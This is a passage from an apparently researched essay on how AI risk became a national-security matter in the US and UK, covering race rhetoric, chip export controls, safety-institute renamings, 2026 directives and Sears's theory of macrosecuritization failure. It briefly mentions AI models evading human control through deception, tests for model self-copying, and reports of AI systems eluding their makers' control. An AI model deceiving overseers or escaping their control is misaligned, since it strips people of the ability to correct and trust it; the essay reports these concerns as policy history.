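- More kinds of people should join the discussion.

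The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* recommended that researchers explore alternatives to full openness, including risk assessments before publication and licences for access to some systems. These measures could make AI research more secretive, but the report presented them as open questions. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because of concerns about misuse.

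Whether the report was a securitizing move depends on the definition. Unlike the founding arguments, it is full of security vocabulary and hostile people. But its framing is mostly risk-based. The attackers it describes are criminals, terrorists and governments in general, including authoritarian governments that spy on their own citizens, and it does not call for beating China. It covers only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, and its remedies are limited to measures such as better testing and disclosure of flaws.

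They also thought that one exceptional measure, export controls on AI, might well be a path to avoid. Governments had tried to control encryption software this way, with poor results, and they noted that AI, like encryption, consists of algorithms, runs on ordinary hardware and has many legitimate uses. But they suggested research on whether governments could monitor the hardware, data and talent that go into AI.

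The workshop came first, so it is unlikely that China's plan or American defence officials turned the field towards malicious use. The report did give existential risk researchers and security professionals a subject they could work on together, and some of its authors soon moved to Washington.

### The early warning about a race

The malicious use report mentioned a "race to the bottom" on AI safety between competing groups and called such threats urgent, but declared them beyond its scope. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who co-wrote the report, had already taken up the subject with his colleague Stephen Cave in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh 2018). The paper noted that people were increasingly describing AI development as a race, sometimes in a military context. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this description had some basis, because companies were competing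 for a small number of talented researchers, and China and other states had announced ambitious national goals.

They separated the danger of describing AI as a race from the danger of an actual race. The description could do harm even if nobody was racing. Many groups have to deliberate for a long time to work out how AI can benefit people widely, and they are less likely to do so if they keep hearing that a rival is about to win. The description could also persuade countries to start racing.

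In an actual race, competitors would be tempted to cut corners on safety and governance. This is the central worry for anyone who accepts the founding arguments, because a team afraid of coming second has less time to find the mistake in its system's goal. A race could also raise the risk of armed conflict. Even winning without an accident or a war would be dangerous, because it would give one group enormous power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh doubted that most groups would use that power responsibly.

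The paper asked AI researchers to help prevent this. Researchers had already influenced the debate on autonomous weapons, so they had some standing to publicly challenge the language of racing. The paper also suggested other ways to describe the development of powerful AI, for instance as a shared project for the global good, or as a technology whose safety matters to every country because all of them will rely on it.

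In the terms of securitization theory, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* was an attempt to stop a securitizing move before an audience accepted it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the paper in November 2017, four months after China's plan. Academics received it well, and it shared the best paper award at a new conference on AI, ethics and society. Its argument rests on reasoning and historical comparison, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh could not yet measure whether talk of a race changes what governments or companies do.

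Some defence specialists in Washington agreed with these academics. In the CNAS essay *Killer Apps* (2019), Paul Scharre rejected the idea that the main danger for a country is falling behind in AI, and argued that the arms race narrative itself adds new risks. But Congress and the White House later adopted the view that Scharre criticised.

### Great powers in the governance agenda

By this time some researchers were making international rivalry a subject of its own. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe told an effective altruism conference in Boston that the world urgently needed research on "AI grand strategy". He drafted a research agenda that July, and Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, published the full version in August of the next year at the Future of Humanity Institute. He wrote it for people who give priority to extreme risks, and he named four sources of catastrophe:

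- AI-powered surveillance and weapons might let a totalitarian government hold on to power indefinitely.
- Great powers might go to war, perhaps with nuclear weapons.
- Someone might build superhuman systems that do not share human values.
- Competition might slowly force everyone to give up what they value in order to keep up.

This list includes rivalry between states as a cause of existential risk. A country might attack early because it expects AI to leave it defenceless later, or automated systems might escalate a crisis too fast for people to manage. Rivalry also makes the third danger worse, because a country in a race may not want to take the time for safety measures. Dafoe was still trying to protect humanity, and he called it "imperative" to look for ways to avoid or end a race.

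The idea of an AI race came from researchers at the same institute, not from the Pentagon. Dafoe cites a model of such a race that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published there in 2013. His agenda gave new attention to states and armies. He devoted part of it to international security and thanked Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, for comments.

In that part, Dafoe asked how likely governments were to "securitize" AI research, meaning treat it as a matter of national security, and what companies could do about it. He also set out an argument that later became important. If a race is coming anyway, and a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, then the leaders arguably ought to stop their abilities from spreading, because a leader with a large margin has room to be careful. Dafoe did not treat this as settled, and he asked whether narrow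 leads really are more dangerous. Still, someone whose only concern is humanity could use this argument to support one country's lead.

Newcomers to the field would soon have come across the security literature. Dafoe recommended a syllabus by Remco Zwetsloot, also of the Future of Humanity Institute. Zwetsloot (2018) put Allen and Chan's study first in a set of readings that he considered the best starting point for most security questions. This is good evidence that the study, written for the head of an intelligence research agency, had become standard reading, though readers may not have adopted its goals.

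The subject also spread through a workshop, a talk and an essay. Foresight Institute's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), a workshop report on coordination between great powers, lists participants from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes and from MIRI. CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* advertised a talk in which Dafoe put his questions, including how to avoid an arms race, to security scholars at Stanford. The investor Ian Hogarth, who later became the first chair of the British government's AI taskforce, argued in *AI Nationalism* that rapid progress in machine learning would create instability between nation states, and Dafoe cited the essay.

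A small group did all this work. Allan Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, that almost a dozen people were working on AI governance at his centre, in the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*.

### Jason Matheny and the people who moved

Jason Matheny's career is the best-documented link between existential risk research and the defence and intelligence community. He researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining IARPA, where he became director in 2015. According to CSET's *Jason Matheny*, he co-led the White House's national plan for AI research in 2016. In 2018, Congress appointed him to its new commission on AI and national security, according to ARLIS, an intelligence research laboratory at the University of Maryland.

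Jason Matheny then became the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank set up in 2019 with a grant from Open Philanthropy. A profile in RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* describes CSET's purpose as averting risk from AI and other new technologies. Matheny joined the White House in 2021 to lead policy on technology and national security. U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) records that he left in July 2022 to run RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the American military.

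Matheny had studied existential risk before he held any of these government posts, so his career looks more like a researcher taking his concerns into government than like the intelligence services taking over the field. He may have thought that intelligence agencies and the White House were good places from which to reduce that risk. His list of jobs does not show what he argued for in meetings or whether his new colleagues changed his mind.

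Several younger researchers followed a similar path. Helen Toner and Carrick Flynn, who had both co-written the malicious use report, went to CSET, as did Zwetsloot. There they wrote for officials about talent, chips and competition with China. In a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, Flynn and his CSET colleague Saif Khan argued that the United States and its allies should use export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep China dependent on them for advanced chips. Khan moved to the National Security Council in April 2021.

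### The commission and the chip controls

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence worked from 2018 to 2021 under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In its final report, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans" and said that the United States must win the competition over AI. According to Transformer, its recommendations included a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

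This is a fairly pure case of national securitization. The commission made the securitizing move, and the enabling audiences were Congress and the executive branch, which could act on its advice. The field's contribution is less clear. Matheny served with more than a dozen other commissioners, many of them from technology companies and the defence establishment. Robert Work, of the CNAS task force, was vice-chair. The commission would probably have warned about China even if nobody from existential risk research had taken part.

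In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. On 7 October the government restricted exports of advanced chips to China. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats the speech as the starting point for those restrictions.

The controls work because companies train large AI models on many specialised chips, and only a few firms can make those chips or the machines that produce them. Sellers now needed a licence that was hard to get (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). The rules also covered chipmaking tools and their components, and stopped Americans from using their skills to help the Chinese industry. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls the controls "a genuine landmark" in relations between the two countries. Its author, Gregory Allen, had written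 the study for Matheny in 2017 and had since worked on AI at the Pentagon.

Tarun Chhabra, a White House official at the time, later explained the reasoning in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said that America and its allies had a large advantage in chipmaking, and that the question was how long they could keep it while China could not yet make the equipment itself.

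Congress, the relevant audience, accepted the case for the export controls. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that both parties welcomed them and that Republicans wanted more. The Commerce Department used its ordinary licensing powers, but few earlier controls had tried to deny a whole country the computing power needed for a general-purpose technology.

Transformer cites a *WIRED* investigation that traced the key work to several people who had overlapped at CSET and in the White House, among them Matheny, Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. That finding and Khan's move from CSET to the National Security Council are fairly strong evidence that people from CSET, a think tank with roots in the field, helped to design the policy. They are weaker evidence that existential risk motivated those people. Of the three, only Matheny is known to have researched it, and he had left the White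 House three months before the rules came out.

Transformer also says that worry about artificial general intelligence partly drove the Biden administration's strategy of containment. But it says key officials became much more worried after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the controls. Buchanan said in an interview in The Cipher Brief (2024) that the same people wrote the administration's AI policy throughout and were thinking about AI before ChatGPT. Their early interest could have come from concern about Chinese weapons and surveillance, which does not depend on superintelligence.

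The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* proposes that in 2021 and 2022 a general concern about misuse of AI turned into a focus on misuse by China. The documents fit this account, since the malicious use report had named no particular country and the commission constantly named China. But the shift could as easily have come from one group winning an argument against another as from a single group changing its mind.

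The wider field also seems not to have known about the plan beforehand. When the first restrictions on chip sales became public, *US restricts GPU sales to China*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relied on press reports to work out what the policy was. Dafoe's argument about leads had pointed towards something like Sullivan's policy, but the similarity does not show that Dafoe influenced Sullivan. Sullivan could have reached the policy from the older and more familiar belief that a great power should stay ahead of its rival.

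### Ó hÉigeartaigh looks again at the race

In 2018, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cave warned that race rhetoric was partly accurate and might make itself true. Eight years later, Transformer's article on research he co-authored goes further. It quotes him calling a race towards decisive strategic advantage, in which whoever first builds artificial general intelligence dominates for good, a "dangerous fiction". He still fears that talk of such a race could start one.

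The article puts much of the blame on technology companies. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, who was facing the Senate after a privacy scandal, warned that limits on American innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Defence contractors used the same warning to argue for larger military budgets. On this account, many of the people who made securitizing moves wanted contracts or lighter regulation, and existential risk researchers played a smaller role. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* reviews the literature and also cites critics who think the narrative serves technology firms and defence contractors. It concludes that securitization largely drives the narrative, with both state actors and policy pundits treating AI as a key to national security.

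The Transformer article argues that the race is a fiction, noting that China's main blueprint for AI does not mention artificial general intelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The latest five-year plan mentions it only cautiously, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a state project to build it would require. This is good reason to doubt that Beijing has been running the race that Altman described to intelligence officials in 2017, but weaker evidence that there is no race at all. Several Chinese companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence, and a government can keep a military programme out of its published plans. Recent Chinese policy also does not show what an American official could reasonably have feared in 2018, when China had just announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030.

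## How did national security bodies become central to AI safety after 2023?

National security bodies became central to AI safety partly because governments decided in 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and security agencies already had much of the expertise on biological, nuclear and cyber weapons. Those agencies were involved almost from the start, when governments were also promising to deal with bias, misinformation and harm to workers. The security work was well established by the time Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, and the main formal change was that they dropped other subjects. The American institute later lost authority to the National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House.

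### The extinction statement and the Bletchley summit

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This was a securitizing move with humanity as the referent object, and its backers were far more prominent than those of the founding years. They named no enemy and asked for no particular measure. But governments already had laboratories, secrecy rules and specialised agencies for pandemics and nuclear war, so a government that took the comparison seriously might well turn to the people who handled those threats.

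Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, accepted part of the warning. He quoted the statement in a speech that October, but added that people did not need to lose sleep over the danger yet and that Britain would not rush to regulate. His speech was closer to risk-based framing than to emergency framing.

His government had announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models in April 2023, before the statement came out. It was inspired by the taskforce that had secured Britain's Covid vaccines. Ian Hogarth became its chair in June, and by September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and had the job of assessing the risks of the most capable models. Its advisory board included Bengio, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Security officials had a formal role in British AI safety work about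 seventeen months before the institute put "security" in its name.

On 1 and 2 November Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked in the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or not. It mentioned cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation and the difficulty of controlling such systems, as well as fairness, bias and privacy. China signed, which is hard to reconcile with treating China as the threat. On the second day, however, a smaller group of allied governments, without China, backed a plan to test new models before release.

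Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes the remit he gave it in 2023, which covered "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme ones. Testing frontier models was new work for the British government. The government did not use emergency powers, and companies gave access to their models voluntarily.

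### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), sets out eight principles. Only the first is mainly about safety and security; the others cover competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. Under the last principle, Biden promised to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors".

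Biden's order divided the safety work among several departments. The Commerce Department, through its standards agency NIST, was to write guidelines for testing models. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, was to build tests for nuclear, biological and chemical threats, among others. Homeland Security had to assess how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons, and the Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies. The AI Safety Institute does not appear in the order; the administration announced it the week of the summit and placed it inside NIST.

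The strictest rules applied to what Biden called dual-use foundation models, meaning large, general models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. As examples, he listed models that might make it much easier for non-experts to build CBRN weapons, find and exploit software flaws on a large scale, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The last is very close to the loss of control that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had worried about, and American policy now listed it beside weapons as a danger to security.

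Companies developing such models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and how the model performed in tests that simulate attacks or misuse. Until NIST published its guidance, they also had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software flaws or a model's ability to copy itself. Until officials worked out a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was probably more than any model had used by then. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

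Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. He also used an existing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks to order rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. On a literal reading, these were emergency powers and therefore exceptional, but Biden mostly required AI developers to report information, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count as ordinary politics. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so he may simply have used the powers he had.

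The order changed what agencies and companies had to do, but Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. In a further order (Federal Register, 2025), he told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one.

### The memorandum of October 2024

Biden had also asked his staff for a memorandum on AI and national security, which he signed on 24 October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts from a much more competitive premise than the order. It warns that the government risks "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it does not act quickly enough, and that foreign states are almost certainly trying to obtain American AI. A classified annex covers matters such as countering adversaries' use of AI.

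The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with AI companies and told it to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before their release. Within 180 days, the institute had to seek early tests of at least two models. Staff would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on their own, or automate the development of other models that could do such things. Biden also told the institute to test, where appropriate, for risks to civil rights, including discrimination and limits on free expression.

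Security agencies were to run the classified tests. The NSA had 120 days to develop a way to measure how much a model could speed up cyberattacks. The Energy Department had the same deadline for nuclear and radiological risks. It was also to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats with Homeland Security and the institute. All the agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. The institute would then warn the developer of a dangerous model and report to the president, through the national security adviser, at least once a year.

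At this point, American security agencies became a planned part of AI safety testing. Biden also told the Defense Department, the NSA and other agencies to prioritize research on AI safety. He suggested interpretability, the study of how models work inside, as one possible subject. Academics and non-profits had already been working on it for years without help from intelligence agencies.

The classified testing is weaker evidence of securitization than it might seem, because testing whether a model can help build a nuclear bomb requires comparing its answers with nuclear secrets, which American law protected long before AI safety became a concern. The same argument is less persuasive for cyberattacks, because researchers study software flaws in public.

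FedScoop reported that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, welcomed the memorandum and the role it gave the institute. But Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union said that national security agencies "must not be left to police themselves". He was concerned about surveillance of people in the United States, a subject few existential risk researchers had written much about.

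It is unclear how much of this plan the agencies carried out. The deadlines for the new tests all fell after Biden left office in January 2025, so the memorandum is better evidence of what his officials intended than of what the agencies did.

### Britain changes "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he explained the decision to Parliament in a written statement and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. His three accounts of the change differ somewhat.

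| | Press release, 14 February | Letter, 24 February | Written statement, 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and freedom of speech | The institute "will not focus on" them | The same, but other parts of the department deal with them | The work "doesn't centre on" them, and other parts of the department deal with them |
| Continuity | Kyle says the work "won't change", but also speaks of a "renewed focus" | The new name "better reflects" the focus on serious risks | The name reflects priorities that staff "have always focussed on" |
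| Danger from the models themselves | No mention | A possibility that Britain cannot afford to ignore | The same, and the institute is "critical" to dealing with it |

The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* warns of people who might use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". The dangers it lists are chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle announced a partnership with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory and a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Hogarth, still chair, said that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security".

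In the letter, Kyle (2025) justified the change to Onwurah by saying that it matched what the public expected of such a body and that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had been rising for 18 months. He also described the collaboration with the defence laboratory as already under way. In the written statement, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) replaced a promise about what the institute would not do with a description of what had never been its main work. Since he had just announced a new team and a narrower remit, the new wording made the decision sound smaller than it was.

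Hogarth's claim is partly right. The GCHQ director had advised the taskforce in 2023, and cyber and biological risks were among its first subjects. But security was not the only focus. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, points out that the institute had also looked at whether AI could manipulate public opinion, or reinforce biases when transport and emergency services use it, and had invited grant applications on these subjects.

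Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" that Kyle had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether anyone else would take on the work. Kyle's letter partly addresses this concern by naming a scheme that funds ways to reduce bias, but that scheme does not test frontier models. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

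Meyer also thought the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI that runs out of control, but Kyle's letter and statement show that this risk stayed in its remit. Both cite the International AI Safety Report of 2025 on risks that might come "from the models themselves". Anyone who had only the press release could have reached Meyer's conclusion. Kyle left out loss of control when he spoke to an audience of security officials, but brought it up when he wrote to Parliament.

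Security may not have been the only motive. Meyer suggested that Britain was following the United States. Earlier that week, both countries had refused to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris, where the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had not come "to talk about AI safety". Kyle also presented the change as a way to help the economy grow, and announced an agreement with Anthropic the same day. The timing fits Meyer's explanation, but British ministers could also have made the decision on their own.

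The institute's remit changed less than its name. It gained one team and formally gave up work on bias, while most of its security work had begun under the old name. Kyle's speech was a securitizing move, but most of the partnerships he was defending predated it.

### The American institute becomes CAISI

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that others had used "the guise of national security" to justify censorship and regulation, as MeriTalk reported, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". A critic of securitization might say something similar, but Lutnick still wanted CAISI to test for security risks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025),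 he wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and on harmful foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. In his view, national security still justified testing models but no longer justified regulating them.

CAISI kept much of the old institute's job. It stayed inside NIST and was still industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing (NIST, 2025), the role Biden had given its predecessor. Three of the risks on Lutnick's list had also been on Biden's, but Lutnick left out systems that act on their own and risks to civil rights, and he added foreign AI as a danger in itself. His list only gave examples, so it doesn't prove that CAISI stopped work on autonomy. Still, the word "demonstrable" seems to leave little room for dangers that nobody has yet observed, which in 2025 included most scenarios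 of losing control of AI.

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented the announcement as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". By contrast, Carvao (2025) called the renaming a pivot away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards innovation, speed and competitiveness.

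Later evidence mostly supports Carvao. In March 2026 CAISI's chief of staff presented its five focus areas (NIST, 2026). CAISI was to help spread AI through the American economy, encourage other countries to adopt American AI, track competition with China, support the secure deployment of American AI, and protect it from adversaries. Only the last two are clearly about security, and both are about securing American AI. The old institute had mainly tried to protect people from what AI might do. Some of the tests may be the same, but their stated purpose is different, so this renaming changed more than the British one did.

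### The NSA moves ahead of the Commerce Department

In June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), whose goal is to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Biden had put a civilian institute at the centre of safety testing and asked the security agencies to share their results with it. Trump's memorandum does not mention the Commerce Department or NIST. The NSA and other agencies are to form partnerships with AI companies, which may include joint exercises to attack models and find their weaknesses. The NSA and the director of national intelligence are also to write standard methods for testing AI in national security work.

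Trump's memorandum is about the AI that security agencies themselves use, so CAISI did not have to stop testing models. But the memorandum cancelled the instructions that had made the institute the collection point for other agencies' results. The same month, Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), let the NSA's director decide which models have cyber abilities that require special handling, with the Commerce Department as one of several advisers on the process.

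Trump continued to treat control as a problem, telling agencies to prioritize research that makes AI reliable, steerable and controllable. He defined control as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. A safety researcher could accept that definition. Biden's order had treated deceptive models as a threat to human control. Trump also worried that suppliers could threaten the government's control, and wanted contracts to ensure that no company could switch off or alter a model that American forces depend on.

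The new memorandum is the clearest case of national securitization in this sequence. It names adversaries, treats the nation as the object to be protected, and assigns tasks to the military and intelligence services. It too has a classified annex. It is less clear how much the memorandum has changed the services' work, because they were already using and testing AI, and many of its deadlines passed only in September and October 2026.

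### "Super Intelligence" and the Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order on terminology. The same day, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The order directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" but left the legal definition unchanged. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so the new term applies even to email filters. Bostrom had used nearly the same word for systems far more capable than any human. Anyone who tracks securitization by counting words will find a sudden rise in mentions of superintelligence in American documents from that autumn, but most of the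 rise will not reflect a change in people's fears.

Only the name changed when CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is the sentence CAISI used in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The Accord is more substantial. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

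According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, Trump asked for the pact after alarming reports of AI systems that had eluded their makers' control. Existential risk researchers had warned of this danger from the beginning. Securitization theory would lead us to expect either an emergency measure or an argument about one, so the president's request for "tremendous self-policing" was surprisingly mild. By early November, his administration had not said how it would check that the companies kept their promises.

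The White House added some deadlines on 3 December, when it said that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before the deadline for deciding what those auditors should check. The Accord is still only a set of promises, but if the audits are thorough, they will change how the companies work, even though national security agencies have no obvious part in them.

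### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI was weak by the time of the Accord. The Associated Press reported that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been CAISSI's acting director. The centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. However, NIST is still accepting comments until February 2027 on one of its drafts, about how to measure the extra ability that AI gives people.

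The White House had been taking a larger part in running the centre for some time. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report from The Information, says that Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it about six months before October. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The administration now planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to both men.

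In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers. Two news organisations have now described a similar shift based on separate accounts, though neither cited a named official.

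Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings on cyberattacks and biological weapons to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should do this work. Others think that closeness to the president could bring more attention and perhaps more money to the centre, which has only $10 million and no permanent director.

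A new reporting line may not change what the staff test. It is also doubtful evidence of securitization, because Cairncross has a security job but Kratsios's is much broader, and neither man runs an intelligence agency. The critics fear that officials will play down a real threat to spare an industry the cost of dealing with it, which is nearly the opposite of securitization. The Associated Press story gives no example of an altered finding, and outsiders will find it difficult to tell whether any have been altered as long as the centre doesn't publish its reports.

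## Is humanity or the nation to be protected, and why does it matter?

A government that wants to protect humanity from AI can treat a rival government as a partner, because both populations face the same danger, whereas one that wants to protect the nation will usually see the rival as the danger. The choice of referent object (what is to be protected) therefore affects whether countries can agree to slow down and how cautious each can be. It matters less for some measures, since a country that guards its models against theft may make other countries safer too, whatever its reasons.

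### Sears's theory of failure

Nathan Sears, who proposed "existential security" in 2020, wrote his doctoral dissertation on why states so rarely take extraordinary action for humanity's survival. He finished it shortly before his death in March 2023. In the abstract, reprinted in the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he concludes that the success of attempts to securitize a threat to humanity depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or compete.

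Sears defined "macrosecuritization failure" roughly as follows. Someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and says that extraordinary action offers a way to survive, but states do not do enough to remove or reduce the danger. He applied the idea to ten attempts since the 1940s:

- The partial successes were nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole.
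- The failures were international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI.

His explanation starts from the absence of a world government. Nobody has both the authority to declare an emergency on humanity's behalf and the means to act on it, so the decision falls to the great powers. They can view the technology as a threat to everyone, which calls for countries to restrain themselves together, or as something that could let an enemy dominate the nation, which calls for getting it first. A country can't easily do both. Once its leaders fear a rival more than the technology itself, they try to get the technology first, and their efforts to protect the nation may increase the danger to everybody.

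Sears thought three conditions influence whether the national story or the humanity story prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence each story's advocates have over their government, and what leaders believe about the threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that the national story may also have a built-in advantage, because a state has a clearer outsider to define itself against than humanity does.

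Atomic energy was one of the three cases Sears studied in detail. In 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control it. The United States had the bomb and would give it up only once controls were in place, while the Soviet Union would not forgo building its own until the Americans had given up theirs. The plan failed, and an arms race followed.

Governments had more success with the ozone hole. In 1987 they agreed in Montreal to cut the use of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the United States and the Soviet Union both joined during the Cold War. The chemicals, which included refrigerator coolants, had little military use, so it was hard to frame the problem as one of national security. But companies could also replace them at a tolerable cost, which may explain the success regardless of how people framed the danger.

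### Problems with the theory

Ten cases is a small sample, and the cases are not independent, since four concern nuclear weapons or atomic energy and two concern the climate. Sears's other detailed cases were the Biological Weapons Convention and AI, and the AI case was still unfinished. With three cases to test three conditions, it is hard to tell which condition mattered.

Sears's definition also guarantees that macrosecuritization failure is dangerous, because he counts an attempt as a failure only if states did too little about the danger. Gideon Futerman, who has used Sears's work to criticise national framings of AI, at first presented this as a finding. When a reader objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition, Futerman agreed that he had worded the point badly and said he could imagine an attempt that failed even though states acted effectively. The open question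 is whether national framings cause the failures. Even there, the explanation is close to what it is supposed to explain, because great powers that agree something threatens humanity and requires extraordinary action have already accepted the securitizing move.

Rivalry between states might also produce both the national framing and the failure. Stalin might well have wanted a bomb in 1946 however anyone described the danger. Some of the successes also served the great powers' own interests. Countries with nuclear weapons benefited from preventing others from getting them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first gave up their biological weapons programmes on national security grounds and negotiated the convention afterwards.

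Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, raised two more objections in Global Policy. He doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also thought that the control of anti-ballistic missiles was an excellent example of great powers cooperating, and asked why Sears had not counted it. But the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences largely to keep nuclear deterrence stable, so they were pursuing national security as they understood it.

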